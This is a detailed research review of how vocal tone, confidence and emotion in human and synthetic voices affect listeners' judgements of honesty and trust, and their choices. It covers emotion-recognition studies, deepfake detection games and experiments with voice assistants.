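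Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021), in *Listeners’ perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, identified what makes a voice sound certain or honest to listeners, without relying on actors. They used software to randomly vary the pitch, loudness and speed of invented words. Twenty French speakers listened to 880 pairs of these recordings and picked the one in each pair that sounded more certain. In another session, a week apart, they picked the one that sounded more dishonest. The researchers then compared the average sound of the chosen recordings with that of the rejected ones. This method, called reverse correlation, reveals which features listeners rely on, even if they cannot describe them.

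Almost the same features affected how certain and how honest speakers sounded. Speakers sounded certain and honest when they started loudly and when their pitch varied little and fell towards the end of the word. Faster speech had the same effect, though less clearly for honesty. Average pitch made no difference. Across the two sessions, listeners gave matching answers to the same pair 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When they unknowingly repeated a pair within a single task, they matched their own earlier answers only 66% to 70% of the time.

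Goupil and colleagues suggest that listeners are picking up signs of mental effort. Trying to recall a half-forgotten fact takes effort, making up a lie may too, and both may disturb the normal flow of speech. If this explanation is right, listeners should not need to know the language to hear the pattern. English and Spanish speakers with no exposure to French judged certainty from the recordings in much the same way as the French listeners.

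A confident tone reliably makes a speaker sound certain, but it makes them sound honest only if the listener does not suspect an act. The researchers applied the certain and doubtful patterns to eight of the original invented words and told 20 listeners that the speakers had been answering questions of varying difficulty. Seventeen heard the patterns as expected, and none heard them the other way round. Another 20 were told that the speakers were playing poker and might be bluffing. Eight of them thought the doubtful voices were lying, seven thought the confident ones were, and five showed no clear preference.

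At McGill University, Xiaoming Jiang and Marc Pell studied how a speaker's confidence affects whether listeners believe them. In their recordings, speakers trying to sound confident talked louder and faster, while unconfident speech was higher in pitch, according to a review by Guyer, Briñol and colleagues (2021), *Paralinguistic Features Communicated through Voice can Affect Appraisals of Confidence*. Fine reports in McGill's *Medicine Focus* that listeners in one of Jiang and Pell's experiments found confident and neutral voices believable and doubtful ones much less so. This suggests that sounding doubtful lowers belief more than sounding confident raises it, perhaps because listeners already largely believe a neutral voice.

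A confident tone seems to help more when something else makes listeners doubt the speaker. McGill University describes a study by Pell's group in which listeners were less likely to believe someone with an unfamiliar accent, unless the speaker sounded confident. How carefully the listener is thinking probably matters too. Guyer and colleagues argue that people who are not thinking hard may assume that someone who sounds sure must be right. People who are thinking carefully look at the evidence, although the voice can still affect how they interpret it. A traveller who asks for a train time gets no argument to examine, so the voice is one of the few things they can judge.

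### How much a confident voice is worth

A confident tone is useful evidence only if confident-sounding people are right more often. Gustafsson, Laukka and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Vocal cues to eyewitness accuracy are detected by listeners* with 51 people who had watched a film of a staged crime and then described it. About 77% of their 3,344 statements were correct. The witnesses spoke louder and faster, with shorter pauses, when they were right, and in nearly the same way when they said they were completely confident.

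The researchers then played some of the statements, half of them correct, to 277 people in Sweden, the United States and India. The witnesses spoke Swedish, which the American and Indian listeners did not understand. Listeners accepted 65% of the correct statements and 59% of the incorrect ones, so they were right about 53% of the time ((65 + 41) / 2), barely better than chance. Their sensitivity, d', was 0.19, far below the values of about 1 in the hypothetical experiment with the voice assistant. The Swedish listeners did not do significantly better than the others.

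Under Bayes' rule, such a judgement should change a listener's mind very little. Suppose 77% of a witness's statements are true, or odds of 3.35 to 1. A typical listener in this experiment was 65/59, or 1.10, times as likely to accept a true statement as a false one. If a statement sounds right to the listener, the odds that it is true therefore rise to 3.69 to 1, a probability of 79%, and if it sounds wrong, the probability falls to 74%. A listener who becomes certain because the witness sounds confident is giving the voice far too much weight.

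Listeners are also poor at telling how confident a speaker is. Their ratings of the witnesses' confidence correlated at 0.30 with loudness but only 0.07 with the confidence the witnesses themselves reported (0.19 for the Swedish listeners). Some people speak loudly whether or not they are confident. Even a perfect reading of confidence would not reveal errors that a witness sincerely believes. *Cognitive and metacognitive markers of memory retrieval performance in speech prosody* examines whether the voice reflects the memory itself or only the speaker's feeling of being sure. If it reflects only the feeling, a witness who is confidently wrong will sound the same as one who is confidently right.

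### Conflicting results on pitch

The difference between friendliness and confidence makes findings on pitch especially hard to interpret. The cheerful voice in Knight's experiment averaged 160 hertz and the neutral one 117, and listeners rated the cheerful voice as more trustworthy. But Guyer and colleagues describe experiments in which digitally lowering a speaker's pitch made the speaker sound more confident and the message more persuasive. Findings on rising pitch also conflict. Several studies have found that a "hello" with rising pitch sounds more trustworthy, but in Goupil's experiment rising pitch made speakers sound doubtful and dishonest.

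Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues reviewed 24 studies of voice and trustworthiness, 14 of them on human speakers. Eleven of those examined average pitch. Four found that lower voices sounded more trustworthy, two found the opposite (one of them only for men), and four found no reliable effect. In the remaining study, listeners trusted lower-voiced men more when the men said something kind, but higher-voiced men more when the men said something hostile, perhaps because a high voice made the hostility less threatening.

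Two of the conflicting studies used the same recordings. McAleer and colleagues found that among the Scottish men saying "hello", those with higher voices tended to score better on a combined measure of trustworthiness and likeability. Later researchers raised or lowered the pitch of recordings from this collection and asked listeners to choose the more trustworthy version. Listeners preferred the lower one. The reviewers suspect that rating scales and forced choices may produce different answers. But McAleer and colleagues also compared different men, who differ in many ways besides pitch that might affect trust, whereas the later experiment changed only the pitch of a given voice, which makes it better evidence about pitch itself.

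The word "trustworthy" also causes confusion. The reviewers found that only six of the 24 studies clearly defined trust or trustworthiness, and all six were about machine voices. Listeners in the studies of human voices may have been judging kindness, honesty or competence, and a different pitch would sound right for each. All 14 studies relied on ratings or similar judgements, so they cannot show whether pitch changes what people do, which may not match their ratings. Fast speech was the strongest acoustic predictor of trust ratings in Schirmer's study, but slower speakers received more trust in Torre and colleagues' investment game.

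### Information or mood?

A pleasant voice may raise trust because listeners treat its tone as information about the speaker. Someone who sounds pleased to see them probably means well, and may also seem friendly by nature. Psychologists use the term "emotion over-generalisation" for inferring a lasting trait from a passing feeling. Schirmer and colleagues tested one of its predictions, that trustworthy voices should share the acoustic features of positive ones, and found mixed support. Both kinds of voice were fast and slightly rough, but positive voices were higher in pitch and trustworthy ones lower.

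Alternatively, the voice may affect the listener's mood. Hearing a cheerful person can cheer people up, and people in a good mood may judge what they encounter more favourably, including the speaker. Listeners would not need to draw any conclusion about the speaker's intentions, and they might not realise the voice had affected them.

Goupil's poker experiment favours the information account, at least for judgements of honesty. The same sounds led some listeners to trust the speaker and others to suspect a bluff, which makes more sense if they were reasoning about motives than if the sound had changed their mood. The experiment used confident and doubtful voices, however, and a cheerful one might work differently. Knight and Schirmer did use cheerful voices, but neither team measured how listeners felt.

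The two explanations make different predictions that researchers could test:

| Test with a cheerful voice | If tone is information | If tone changes mood |
|---|---|---|
| Tell listeners that the speaker gains by deceiving them | The extra trust disappears or reverses | Much of the extra trust remains |
| Afterwards, ask listeners to judge an unrelated person | No change | They trust that person more too |
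| Tell listeners that background music is lifting their mood | Little change | The extra trust shrinks, because listeners blame the music for how they feel |

A sad voice would be another test of these accounts. Someone who gives bad news in a sad tone sounds sincere, so trust could rise under the information account. The mood account predicts that trust will fall, because the voice makes the listener feel worse.

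To test whether a cheerful voice raises trust by improving listeners' mood, researchers would have to change people's mood by some other means, such as a film clip, before they hear the voice. Asking listeners how they feel would not be enough. If a cheerful voice raised both mood and trust, the better mood might have caused the trust, but listeners might equally feel better because they had already decided that the speaker was friendly.

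## Do listeners hear the same emotions in a synthetic voice?

Listeners can usually recognise the emotion in a synthetic voice, but they make more mistakes than with human speech. In two experiments published in 2025, their accuracy was 7 and 15 percentage points lower for the synthetic voices. Listeners also rated those voices as less natural or less attractive, though they often mistook them for human. By late 2026 people preferred the best commercial voices to ordinary recordings of people, but that preference does not show how well they recognise the emotion in those voices.

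### Recognising the emotion

Fan and Liu (2025), in *When Machines Speak with Feeling*, compared human speech with speech generated by Seed-TTS, a text-to-speech model. Trained speakers recorded 20 neutral Mandarin sentences, such as "The package will arrive today", in happy, sad, angry, frightened and neutral tones. Seed-TTS generated the same sentences in the same tones. Thirty-eight listeners at a Chinese university then chose which of the five tones they heard. They were right 79.82% of the time for the human voices and 72.65% for the synthetic ones, so they made about a third more mistakes with Seed-TTS.

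The gap in recognition between human and synthetic clips was larger for sadness and fear than for anger and happiness. Listeners recognised 81.87% of the sad human clips but only 69.85% of the sad synthetic ones, and for fear the figures were 69.47% and 61.08%. Fan and Liu suggest that sadness and fear depend on subtler changes in pitch and timing, which the model reproduced less well.

The result for sadness is firmer than the one for fear. Fan and Liu write that each listener heard 20 clips, but their statistics imply 1,900 answers, or 50 per listener. If each emotion accounted for a fifth of those answers, the gap is about 2.8 standard errors for sadness but only 1.7 for fear, so the fear result could be chance.

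Listeners rated the emotions as equally intense in both kinds of voice, but they misidentified the emotion more often when the voice was synthetic.

Bruder, Breda and Larrouy-Maestri (2025), in *Attractive synthetic voices*, found a wider gap in an online experiment with 75 Americans. The listeners heard four human and four synthetic voices each say "Kids are talking by the door" in four tones. They could answer happy, sad, angry or "none of the above". They classified 67% of the human clips correctly and 51.8% of the synthetic ones.

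Two features of this experiment may exaggerate the gap. The researchers generated the synthetic voices in December 2022, so the result applies to technology that is now four years old. They also had to use whatever tones the voice companies offered. One company had no "sad" setting, so the researchers used "tired" instead. A listener who correctly heard tiredness might well have chosen "none of the above", which counted as a mistake. Bruder and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison of emotions was not strictly fair.

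Juslin and Laukka's index pi, on which 0.5 is guessing, allows a comparison of the two experiments:

| | Options | Human voices | Synthetic voices | Pi, human | Pi, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and Liu, all emotions | 5 | 79.8% | 72.7% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Fan and Liu, sadness | 5 | 81.9% | 69.9% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Fan and Liu, fear | 5 | 69.5% | 61.1% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Bruder and colleagues, all emotions | 4 | 67.0% | 51.8% | 0.86 | 0.76 |

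Seed-TTS scored about the same as the average of 0.90 that Juslin and Laukka calculated for human speakers, so a synthetic voice can convey emotion clearly enough for an experiment on trust. Seed-TTS is still less expressive than a person, since the same listeners did better with human recordings of the same sentences.

Earlier research also found that listeners can still get a general impression of a speaker's emotion when they have trouble naming it. Duville, Alonso-Valerdi and Ibarra-Zarate (2022), in *Neuronal and behavioral affective perceptions of human and naturalness-reduced emotional prosodies*, edited recordings of Mexican speakers to make them progressively less natural. Listeners became worse at naming the emotion but could still judge how pleasant and how aroused the speaker sounded. Bruder and colleagues describe similar experiments from 2022 and 2023, in which Gessinger and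 her team made Amazon's Alexa sound increasingly happy. American and German listeners heard rising arousal, as they did with a human voice, but their ratings of pleasantness were less consistent. An assistant meant to sound worried may therefore sound only agitated.

### Jitter, shimmer and naturalness

Fan and Liu's listeners noticed a larger difference between human and synthetic voices in naturalness than in emotion. On a seven-point scale, they rated the naturalness of the human voices at about 5.5 and the synthetic ones at about 4.0.

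Part of the explanation may lie in tiny irregularities in human speech. The vocal folds open and close many times a second, and no two cycles are exactly alike. Jitter is the variation in the length of the cycles:

jitter = average difference between neighbouring cycles / average cycle length

For example, each cycle of a 200-hertz voice lasts 5 milliseconds. If neighbouring cycles differ in length by 0.05 milliseconds on average, jitter is 1%. Shimmer is the same calculation for the strength of each cycle. Listeners don't hear these variations individually, but a voice with a lot of variation sounds rough, and one with very little can sound mechanical.

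In Fan and Liu's recordings, naturalness ratings correlated at about 0.73 with jitter and 0.76 with shimmer. They infer that a little roughness makes a voice sound real. But if they calculated the correlations across human and synthetic clips together, almost any feature that distinguished the two groups would correlate with naturalness, whether or not it affected listeners' ratings. The synthetic clips also had a lower sampling rate than the original human recordings, which may have affected how natural they sounded. A better test would be to add jitter and shimmer to a synthetic voice and see whether its ratings rise.

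Duville and colleagues also found that stressed and unstressed syllables differed less in length and pitch in IBM's synthetic voices than in human speech. Naturalness varies widely between products too. Bakkouche, McGhee and colleagues (2025) compared human speech with voice clones, which are synthetic copies of the speakers' voices, from three systems. Listeners rated ElevenLabs' clones about as natural as the human originals, but rated those from StyleTTS-2 and XTTS-v2 lower.

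### Happy and confident voices

Bruder's listeners liked both human and synthetic voices more when they heard them as happy, and less when they heard them as sad or angry. Besides naming the emotion, they rated how attractive each voice was and how much they would like to interact with the speaker. Sounding angry lowered ratings more for human voices than for synthetic ones. Overall, human voices scored 4.28 out of 7 for attractiveness and synthetic ones 3.45.

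These averages hide wide disagreement between listeners. Different listeners' ratings of attractiveness had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When the same listeners rated some of the clips again, the alpha between their first and second ratings was 0.71. Their tastes were therefore fairly stable but differed from person to person. A warm voice that users like on average may leave many of them indifferent, or even put them off.

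It is also less clear whether an expressive voice improves a conversation. Bruder and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Zhu's team with a chatbot that used Alexa's voice. Users noticed when the voice was more expressive but did not rate the bot as more likeable or the conversation as more engaging.

For questions of fact, a confident tone is probably more relevant than a happy one. *Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?* (2025) tested both confident and doubtful speech. The study used recordings of eight speakers making ten factual statements in each tone, plus clones of those recordings made with Huawei's voice assistant. Forty native Chinese speakers rated all 320 utterances on 16 scales, including friendliness, trustworthiness and how human the voice sounded.

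The human voices scored higher on most scales, including trustworthiness and confidence. But ratings of the clones generally rose more steeply as the voice sounded more confident. The table gives the rise, in points on a seven-point scale, for each standard deviation of extra confidence:

| Rating | Human voices | Cloned voices |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds human | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| Friendly | 0.21 | 0.56 |
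| Attractive | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Trustworthy | 0.97 | 1.05 |
| Dominant | 1.02 | 0.88 |

Sounding confident was strongly linked to trustworthiness for both kinds of voice, and the clones sounded slightly more confident. The two kinds of voice differed more in how human and how friendly they sounded.

These figures are based on how confident each listener thought the voice sounded, so they do not directly measure the effect of the speaker's tone. A listener who liked a clip may have rated it highly for both confidence and trustworthiness. Comparing the utterances by the tone the speakers used would avoid this problem.

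The researchers also combined the scales into broader measures, including "vocal expressiveness". Human speakers who scored higher on this measure were more appealing, but there was no significant relationship for clones. The researchers suggest that listeners treat AI voices as an out-group, much as they might treat speakers with a foreign accent. However, the measure consisted mainly of speed, loudness, squeakiness, dominance and confidence, so it is a poor guide to emotion. Listeners also thought the clones spoke faster than the humans, and speaking even faster may not have made the clones more appealing.

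### Can listeners tell that a voice is synthetic?

Near the end of Bruder's experiment, listeners sorted all the clips into human and AI. They correctly identified 85.6% of the human clips but only 55.2% of the synthetic ones. They could tell the two apart better than chance (their sensitivity, d', was about 1.2), but they missed many synthetic clips partly because they were reluctant to answer "AI". Individual listeners correctly identified between 19% and 100% of the synthetic clips.

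Listeners found synthetic voices hardest to identify as synthetic when the voices sounded angry. Bruder and colleagues suspect that people still expect machines to sound unemotional. If so, an emotional tone would make a voice seem human.

The largest study of this question is an online game that Müller and Choong (2026) describe in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*. It collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players, who heard real recordings and clips from 138 speech systems and labelled each one real or fake. The researchers compared the results with those of a similar game in 2021. The values of d' below follow from their percentages:

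| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake clips correctly identified | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real clips correctly identified | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.21 | 0.92 |

Müller and Choong conclude that listeners have become more suspicious of real speech, not worse at hearing flaws in fakes. But greater suspicion alone should have led players to catch more fakes. If they had kept their 2021 sensitivity while doubting as many real clips as they did in 2026, they would have caught about 80% of the fakes instead of 71%. The figures suggest that real and fake speech have also become harder to tell apart. Some of the change may be due to the clips, which differed between the two years.

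Players caught 61.3% of the fakes from commercial systems, compared with about 75% of those from an older type of model. They improved somewhat with practice, from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after more than 15, although the people who kept playing may have been better from the start. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, a 2026 laboratory study, found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic speech without making their answers more accurate.

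People may also hear that something is wrong without concluding that the voice is synthetic. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the parts of 20 clips that sounded artificial. The participants marked only 8.3% of the fully synthetic speech, yet they rated its quality lower than that of real speech. The 8.3% probably understates what they noticed, since someone who flagged one odd word would have marked only a fraction of a second. When the researchers combined everyone's marks, all five fully synthetic clips came out as partly synthetic.

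Clones of particular people are at least as convincing. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites an experiment in which listeners thought a clone and the original were the same person about 80% of the time, but were right about whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time. According to Queen Mary University of London's *AI generated voices now indistinguishable from real human voices*, a 2025 study found that clones can sound as real as human voices. It did not find "hyperrealism", in which people judge AI voices to be human more often than real ones, as they do with some AI-generated faces.

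Failing to detect synthetic speech is more dangerous in fraudulent phone calls than with voice assistants, because people who open an assistant already know it is a machine. The failure still matters for research on assistants, since Fan and Liu found in a second experiment that what listeners believe about a voice can affect their trust.

### Newer speech models

Tests from 2026 show that how hard an emotion is to recognize depends on the technology. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A barrier or a booster?*, used voice conversion, which keeps the words and pitch pattern of a recording but replaces the speaker's voice with another. Seventeen Mandarin speakers heard a broadcasting student's emotional recordings and converted versions of them. The odds of recognizing happiness correctly (right answers divided by wrong ones) were 7.7 times as high for the human version as for the converted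 one. The ratio was 2.4 for anger, 1.9 for sadness and 1.5 for fear, but the difference for fear was not statistically significant.

Fan and Liu had found almost the reverse, with a small gap for happiness and a larger one for fear. Voice conversion may preserve the pitch of a happy voice but damage the voice quality that helps listeners distinguish happiness from anger. Xu's experiment used only one actress, so her way of sounding happy or afraid could also explain the difference.

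Some errors come from the human performance that a system copies. Chen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge*, used the IndexTTS2 model to say new sentences in the tone of actors' recordings. Three people listened to 150 of the resulting clips and chose from five emotions for each. Their majority choice matched the intended emotion 64.6% of the time. Their mistakes resembled those that listeners had made with the original actors. When the researchers replayed misjudged clips, the synthetic version still sounded like the recording it was based on. The task was harder than usual because the words often contradicted the tone, as when a compliment was spoken in an angry voice, but the researchers had already used software to discard clips that clearly had the wrong emotion.

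Adding sounds such as laughter, crying and screams can make the emotion much clearer. In *Toward Natural Emotional Text-To-Speech System with Fine-Grained Non-Verbal Expression Control* (2026), listeners recognised fear 82.7% of the time when the system could scream, which the researchers describe as an improvement of about 36% over speech alone. They recognised sadness 98.3% of the time, but anger only 64.3%. However, screams are unsuitable for routine tasks such as reading out train times, and the higher recognition rate does not show that the model conveys fear better through tone of voice.

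Developers often use software instead of listeners to judge whether a voice conveys the right emotion. Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech* that this can be badly misleading. They trained a widely used emotion recogniser on human speech. It identified the emotion correctly in 99.64% of one collection of human recordings, but in 15.31% of synthetic versions of the same sentences, about what guessing among seven emotions would give. People had already checked the synthetic clips and removed any in which the emotion was unclear.

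This makes it hard to interpret *Beyond Controllability* (2026), a study of seven systems that take written instructions about tone. In several of them, a machine classifier labelled most clips neutral whatever emotion the researchers requested. Qwen3-TTS did best, but the classifier still labelled its "angry" speech neutral slightly more often than angry. The classifier may have missed emotions that a person would hear. But some of the flatness is probably real, because Ge and colleagues also found that most speech models failed to convey distinct emotions to human listeners.

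Listeners complain about flat voices too. The research company Askable Labs (2026) had raters make 15,217 comparisons between 17 text-to-speech models and recordings of real interviews. The raters criticized flat, monotonous delivery 1,128 times, the wrong emotion 500 times and too much emotion 452 times. Even so, they preferred eight of the models to the human recordings overall. The top four, led by ElevenLabs' Eleven v4, also scored higher than the human recordings on naturalness and on how well the emotion suited the words.

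The best models thus sound as natural as human speakers, at least in ordinary recordings. The comparison favored them, because many of the interviews were muffled or had background noise, and the speakers often described emotional events in a matter-of-fact way. Synthetic voices are also now as clear as human ones. Neuroscience News reports a 2026 experiment in which voice clones were up to 13.4% more intelligible than their human originals against background noise.

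The gap in recognising emotions remained in Xu's experiment, but it used voice conversion rather than a leading commercial model. Askable's raters judged whether a tone suited the words, which they could do without being able to name the emotion from the voice alone. Researchers could test whether the recognition gap has closed too by repeating Fan and Liu's first experiment with Eleven v4 or GPT‑Live in place of Seed-TTS.

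## Does an emotional synthetic voice raise trust in the machine?

People tend to like machines that speak with more expression, but there is little experimental evidence that a warm or cheerful tone makes people follow a machine's advice more often. The effect on trust ratings is mixed, and some cheerful voices lowered them. The main exception is an experiment with Mandarin speakers, where an authoritative or emotional voice roughly tripled the share of people who picked a particular answer.

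Some of the evidence on liking comes from ordinary use. *Quantifying the Effects of Prosody Modulation on User Engagement and Satisfaction* (2020) draws on thousands of conversations between Amazon customers and a chatbot in the 2018 Alexa Prize, a competition for conversational agents. Changing the prosody of the chatbot's replies made users more satisfied with them and in some cases more engaged, especially when the topic was games or travel. But someone can enjoy talking to an assistant without trusting the information it gives.

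Most of the experiments on trust also leave accuracy out, so they can't show whether people end up trusting the machine too much.

### "Human" or "AI"

Fan and Liu followed their test of emotion recognition with an experiment on trust. They recruited 53 new volunteers at the same Chinese university and told 26 of them that all the voices they would hear were human, and the other 27 that all were AI. In fact, human speakers had recorded half of the clips, and Seed-TTS had generated the rest.

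Each participant heard four short messages, one each in an angry, happy, neutral and sad tone. A few lines on the screen described the situation. The speaker might be announcing a timetable change, commenting on a piece of work, giving personal advice or asking for a donation. Participants rated their trust in the speaker and their empathy from 1 to 7. Where relevant, they also said how likely they were to follow the advice or to donate, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100.

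The label had a large effect. People who thought the speaker was human gave trust ratings 1.16 points higher and empathy ratings 1.25 points higher, and scored 14.93 points higher on following advice. The effect on donations was larger, at r = 0.801. If this is a rank-biserial correlation, which is common for the test used, someone in the "human" group would report more willingness to donate than someone in the "AI" group in about 90% of random pairings. People may have suspected that a machine asking for money was a scam.

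Tone mattered much less. Participants trusted happy and neutral voices slightly more than angry ones, but Fan and Liu report no advantage for happy voices over neutral ones, which is the relevant comparison for a developer who wants to make an assistant warmer. They also found that emotion did not significantly affect whether participants followed advice, either alone or combined with the label.

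The 1.16-point figure probably overstates the label's average effect on trust. When a statistical model lets the label's effect vary with emotion, the main coefficient is usually the effect for one baseline emotion. Fan and Liu's comparisons all use anger as the baseline, and the label's standardised effect was largest for anger (1.365 standard deviations, compared with 0.733 for sadness and 0.572 for happiness). If 1.16 points is the gap for angry voices, one standard deviation is about 0.85 points, and the gap would be about 0.6 points for sad voices and 0.5 for happy ones.

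The same reading changes one of the empathy results. Fan and Liu report that a sad voice received 0.397 points more empathy than an angry one, and that the human label "partially offset" this advantage. But the offset was 0.779 points, nearly twice the advantage, so people who thought the speaker was human would have felt about 0.4 points less empathy for the sad voice than for the angry one. This is hard to explain and suggests that the smaller effects in this experiment are fragile.

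Users of a voice assistant already know that it is a machine, so they resemble the group that heard the "AI" label. It is unclear whether that group's lower trust was sensible or excessive, because the speakers had no track record and nobody found out whether their advice was good. Fan and Liu also did not report whether listeners trusted the human recordings more than the synthetic ones under the same label, so the experiment shows how believing that a voice is synthetic affects trust, but not how the sound of the voice affects it.

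### How much could the experiment have missed?

Fan and Liu's result for advice is weak evidence that tone makes no difference. One problem is that they tied each emotion to particular situations:

| Situation | Tones used | Question about behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Change of timetable | Neutral, sad | Request for feedback |
| Comments on a project | Angry, happy | Would you follow this advice? |
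| Personal advice | Sad, happy | Would you follow this advice? |
| Request for a donation | Neutral, angry | How likely are you to donate? |

Comparing the happy and neutral voices therefore also means comparing advice with requests or announcements. In the project scenario, the happy speaker praised the work and the angry speaker criticised it, so the words changed along with the tone. These differences could easily have hidden a real effect of tone. According to this design, nobody heard advice in a neutral voice, yet Fan and Liu show an advice score for that voice without explaining which situation it came from.

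The sample was also small. For a comparison in which everyone hears both tones, the smallest difference that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × s / √n

where n is the number of people and s is the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two scores. (The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% chance.) Fan and Liu do not report s, but 25 points would be unremarkable on a 100-point scale. With 53 people, the smallest detectable difference would then be about 10 points. If a happy voice really raised advice-following by five points, an experiment of this size would find a significant effect only about three times in ten.

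The result makes it unlikely that tone affects trust as much as the label does, at least in these situations. Tone could still have an effect a third as large, which would matter for an assistant with millions of users.

Participants also only stated their intentions. Nobody gave away money or lived with the consequences of bad advice, and a person who rates their willingness to follow a suggestion at 60 out of 100 may not follow it.

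### Cheerful advisers

Two experiments came closer to recording what people do. In the first, *The Effect of Audio-Visual Smiles on Social Influence* (Torre, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021), visitors to a Dublin museum imagined they had crash-landed on the moon. They ranked six objects, including a rope, a life raft and a tank of milk, by how useful each would be for survival. A lifelike animated character then described the objects and proposed a different order, always reversing the visitor's top five so that everyone faced the same amount of disagreement. The visitors then ranked the objects again.

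An actor recorded the character's lines in a smiling and a neutral voice, so the results concern human speech played through a machine character. In a separate test, online listeners who heard only the voice rated the smiling version as more positive and more aroused, so the smile was audible.

The researchers measured influence by counting the pairs of objects that the visitor and the character still ranked in opposite orders at the end. Six objects make 15 pairs, and the visitor and character always disagreed on ten at the start. In the largest experiment, 597 visitors each saw and heard the character with one of the four combinations of smiling or neutral face and voice. Its expression made no overall difference to how far they followed its advice. With about 150 people for each combination, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of a third of a standard deviation between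 any two combinations, so this null result is stronger evidence than Fan and Liu's.

Another 78 visitors heard the voice without seeing the face. After adjustment for age, gender and visitors' impressions of the character, the smiling voice left 0.58 more pairs in disagreement than the neutral one (95% confidence interval from 0.47 fewer to 1.63 more). The smiling voice could have made the character slightly more persuasive, but the data fit a loss of influence better. The neutral voice did significantly better for objects that visitors had first placed fifth (p = 0.02), but the researchers examined four positions, and chance alone would produce at least one result this strong in about 8% of such sets of tests.

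The smiling voice did not increase visitors' trust ratings or their tendency to follow the character. Among visitors who both saw and heard the character, those who got a smiling face with a neutral voice trusted it most, significantly more than those who got a smiling face with a smiling voice. Visitors who rated the character as more trustworthy also tended to follow it more.

In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *How Emotional Expressiveness Affects Trust Formation in a Conversational Decision Support System*, Zhang (2023) studied an assistant that helped people find a house to rent. Zhang analysed data from 151 native English speakers, about half of the planned 305. Four groups used a voice assistant, each with a different combination of pitch (low or high) and wording (plain, such as "noted", or enthusiastic, such as "wonderful"). Two more groups used a text version,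 one with plain wording and the other with enthusiastic wording.

| Version | Average trust (1–5) | Viewed all recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Low pitch, plain words | 3.41 | 67% |
| Low pitch, enthusiastic words | 3.85 | 74% |
| High pitch, plain words | 3.30 | 79% |
| High pitch, enthusiastic words | 3.23 | 84% |
| Text, plain words | 3.64 | 92% |
| Text, enthusiastic words | 3.57 | 81% |

The high-pitched voice, which Zhang had expected to raise trust, scored about 0.4 points lower than the low-pitched one, averaged over both kinds of wording. The first statistical test suggested that prosody mattered (p = 0.037), but it treated text as a third kind of prosody, and follow-up tests found no significant difference between any two versions. The effect also disappeared (p = 0.425) when Zhang controlled for people's affinity for technology and general readiness to trust automation, so the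 groups may just have differed in how trusting they were.

Differences in behaviour were not significant either, but they were in the same direction. Users of the high-pitched voice were more likely to look at every recommendation, and they chose the right house 83% of the time, compared with 72% for the low-pitched voice. Checking every recommendation was a good idea because each person did one search with an accurate assistant and one with an inaccurate assistant that mixed five wrong houses in with the right one.

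The thesis is a limited test of emotion because raising the pitch does not by itself make a voice sound happy, and Zhang changed only the short phrases the assistant used to acknowledge what the user had said.

### Steering people towards one option

The largest effects of tone come from a study of manipulation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, asked whether a company could use a synthetic voice to push customers towards a product or a false claim. They used female Mandarin voices from a commercial speech engine in six styles, including neutral, authoritative, friendly and emotional. Twenty-four listeners first tried to identify the styles and were right 72.2% of the time.

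In the main experiment, 36 people with an average age of 22.6 used a mock website to shop and to look up information. In one kind of task, they heard several options and chose one. The researchers compared how often people chose a target option when it had a neutral voice and when it had one of the special voices:

| Task | Voice for the target option | Chosen with neutral voice | Chosen with special voice |
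|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Authoritative | 2.9% | 35.3% |
| Shopping | Authoritative, exaggerated | 2.9% | 61.7% |
| Looking up information | Authoritative | 22.7% | 77.3% |
| Looking up information | Emotional | 27.2% | 81.8% |
| Looking up information | Friendly | 34.8% | 55.9% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the largest change as an increase of 2,027.6%, a figure that depends on a tiny baseline. The percentages match 1 choice in 34 for the neutral voice and 21 in 34 for the exaggerated authoritative one. If one more person had chosen the product in the neutral voice, the increase would have been 950%. The rise of 59 percentage points is a better description, and it is still very large. For the authoritative voice in the information task, the figures match a rise from 5 choices in 22 to 17 in 22, which is also far too large to attribute to chance.

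These results may reflect contrast more than trust. The special voice seems to have made the target option stand out from alternatives read in a neutral voice. People may have noticed and remembered it better, or guessed that the system was recommending it. A voice assistant that always speaks in the same warm tone offers no such contrast. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have some participants hear every option in the authoritative voice. If the voice works by standing out, the target should lose its advantage.

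Contrast can't be the only explanation, because the friendly voice also stood out and had a much smaller effect on the choice of information. The authoritative voice was slower and slightly lower than the neutral one. It may have sounded as if the speaker knew the answer, like the confident human voices that listeners find believable.

The targets in the information task were false claims, so people who chose them were making a mistake. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing that tone causes over-reliance. But the researchers did not test true claims in the same way, and an authoritative voice might have increased people's choice of those just as much.

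### A tone that suits the task

Zhang and colleagues also asked people to rate their trust or interest in buying on seven-point scales. The effects on these ratings were much smaller and often negative. When the assistant tried to persuade people that information was true, the emotional voice raised trust slightly, from 4.97 to 5.20, but the friendly voice lowered it from 4.91 to 4.42 and the urgent voice from 4.78 to 3.85. In a related task on the credibility of reviews, the emotional voice reduced trust by almost a full point.

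For shopping, by contrast, the emotional voice raised people's intention to buy from 3.12 to 3.76, and the friendly voice raised it from 2.88 to 3.23. In interviews, several participants said an enthusiastic voice suited a sales pitch but made factual information sound less serious. One said the friendly voice "felt too casual for the context".

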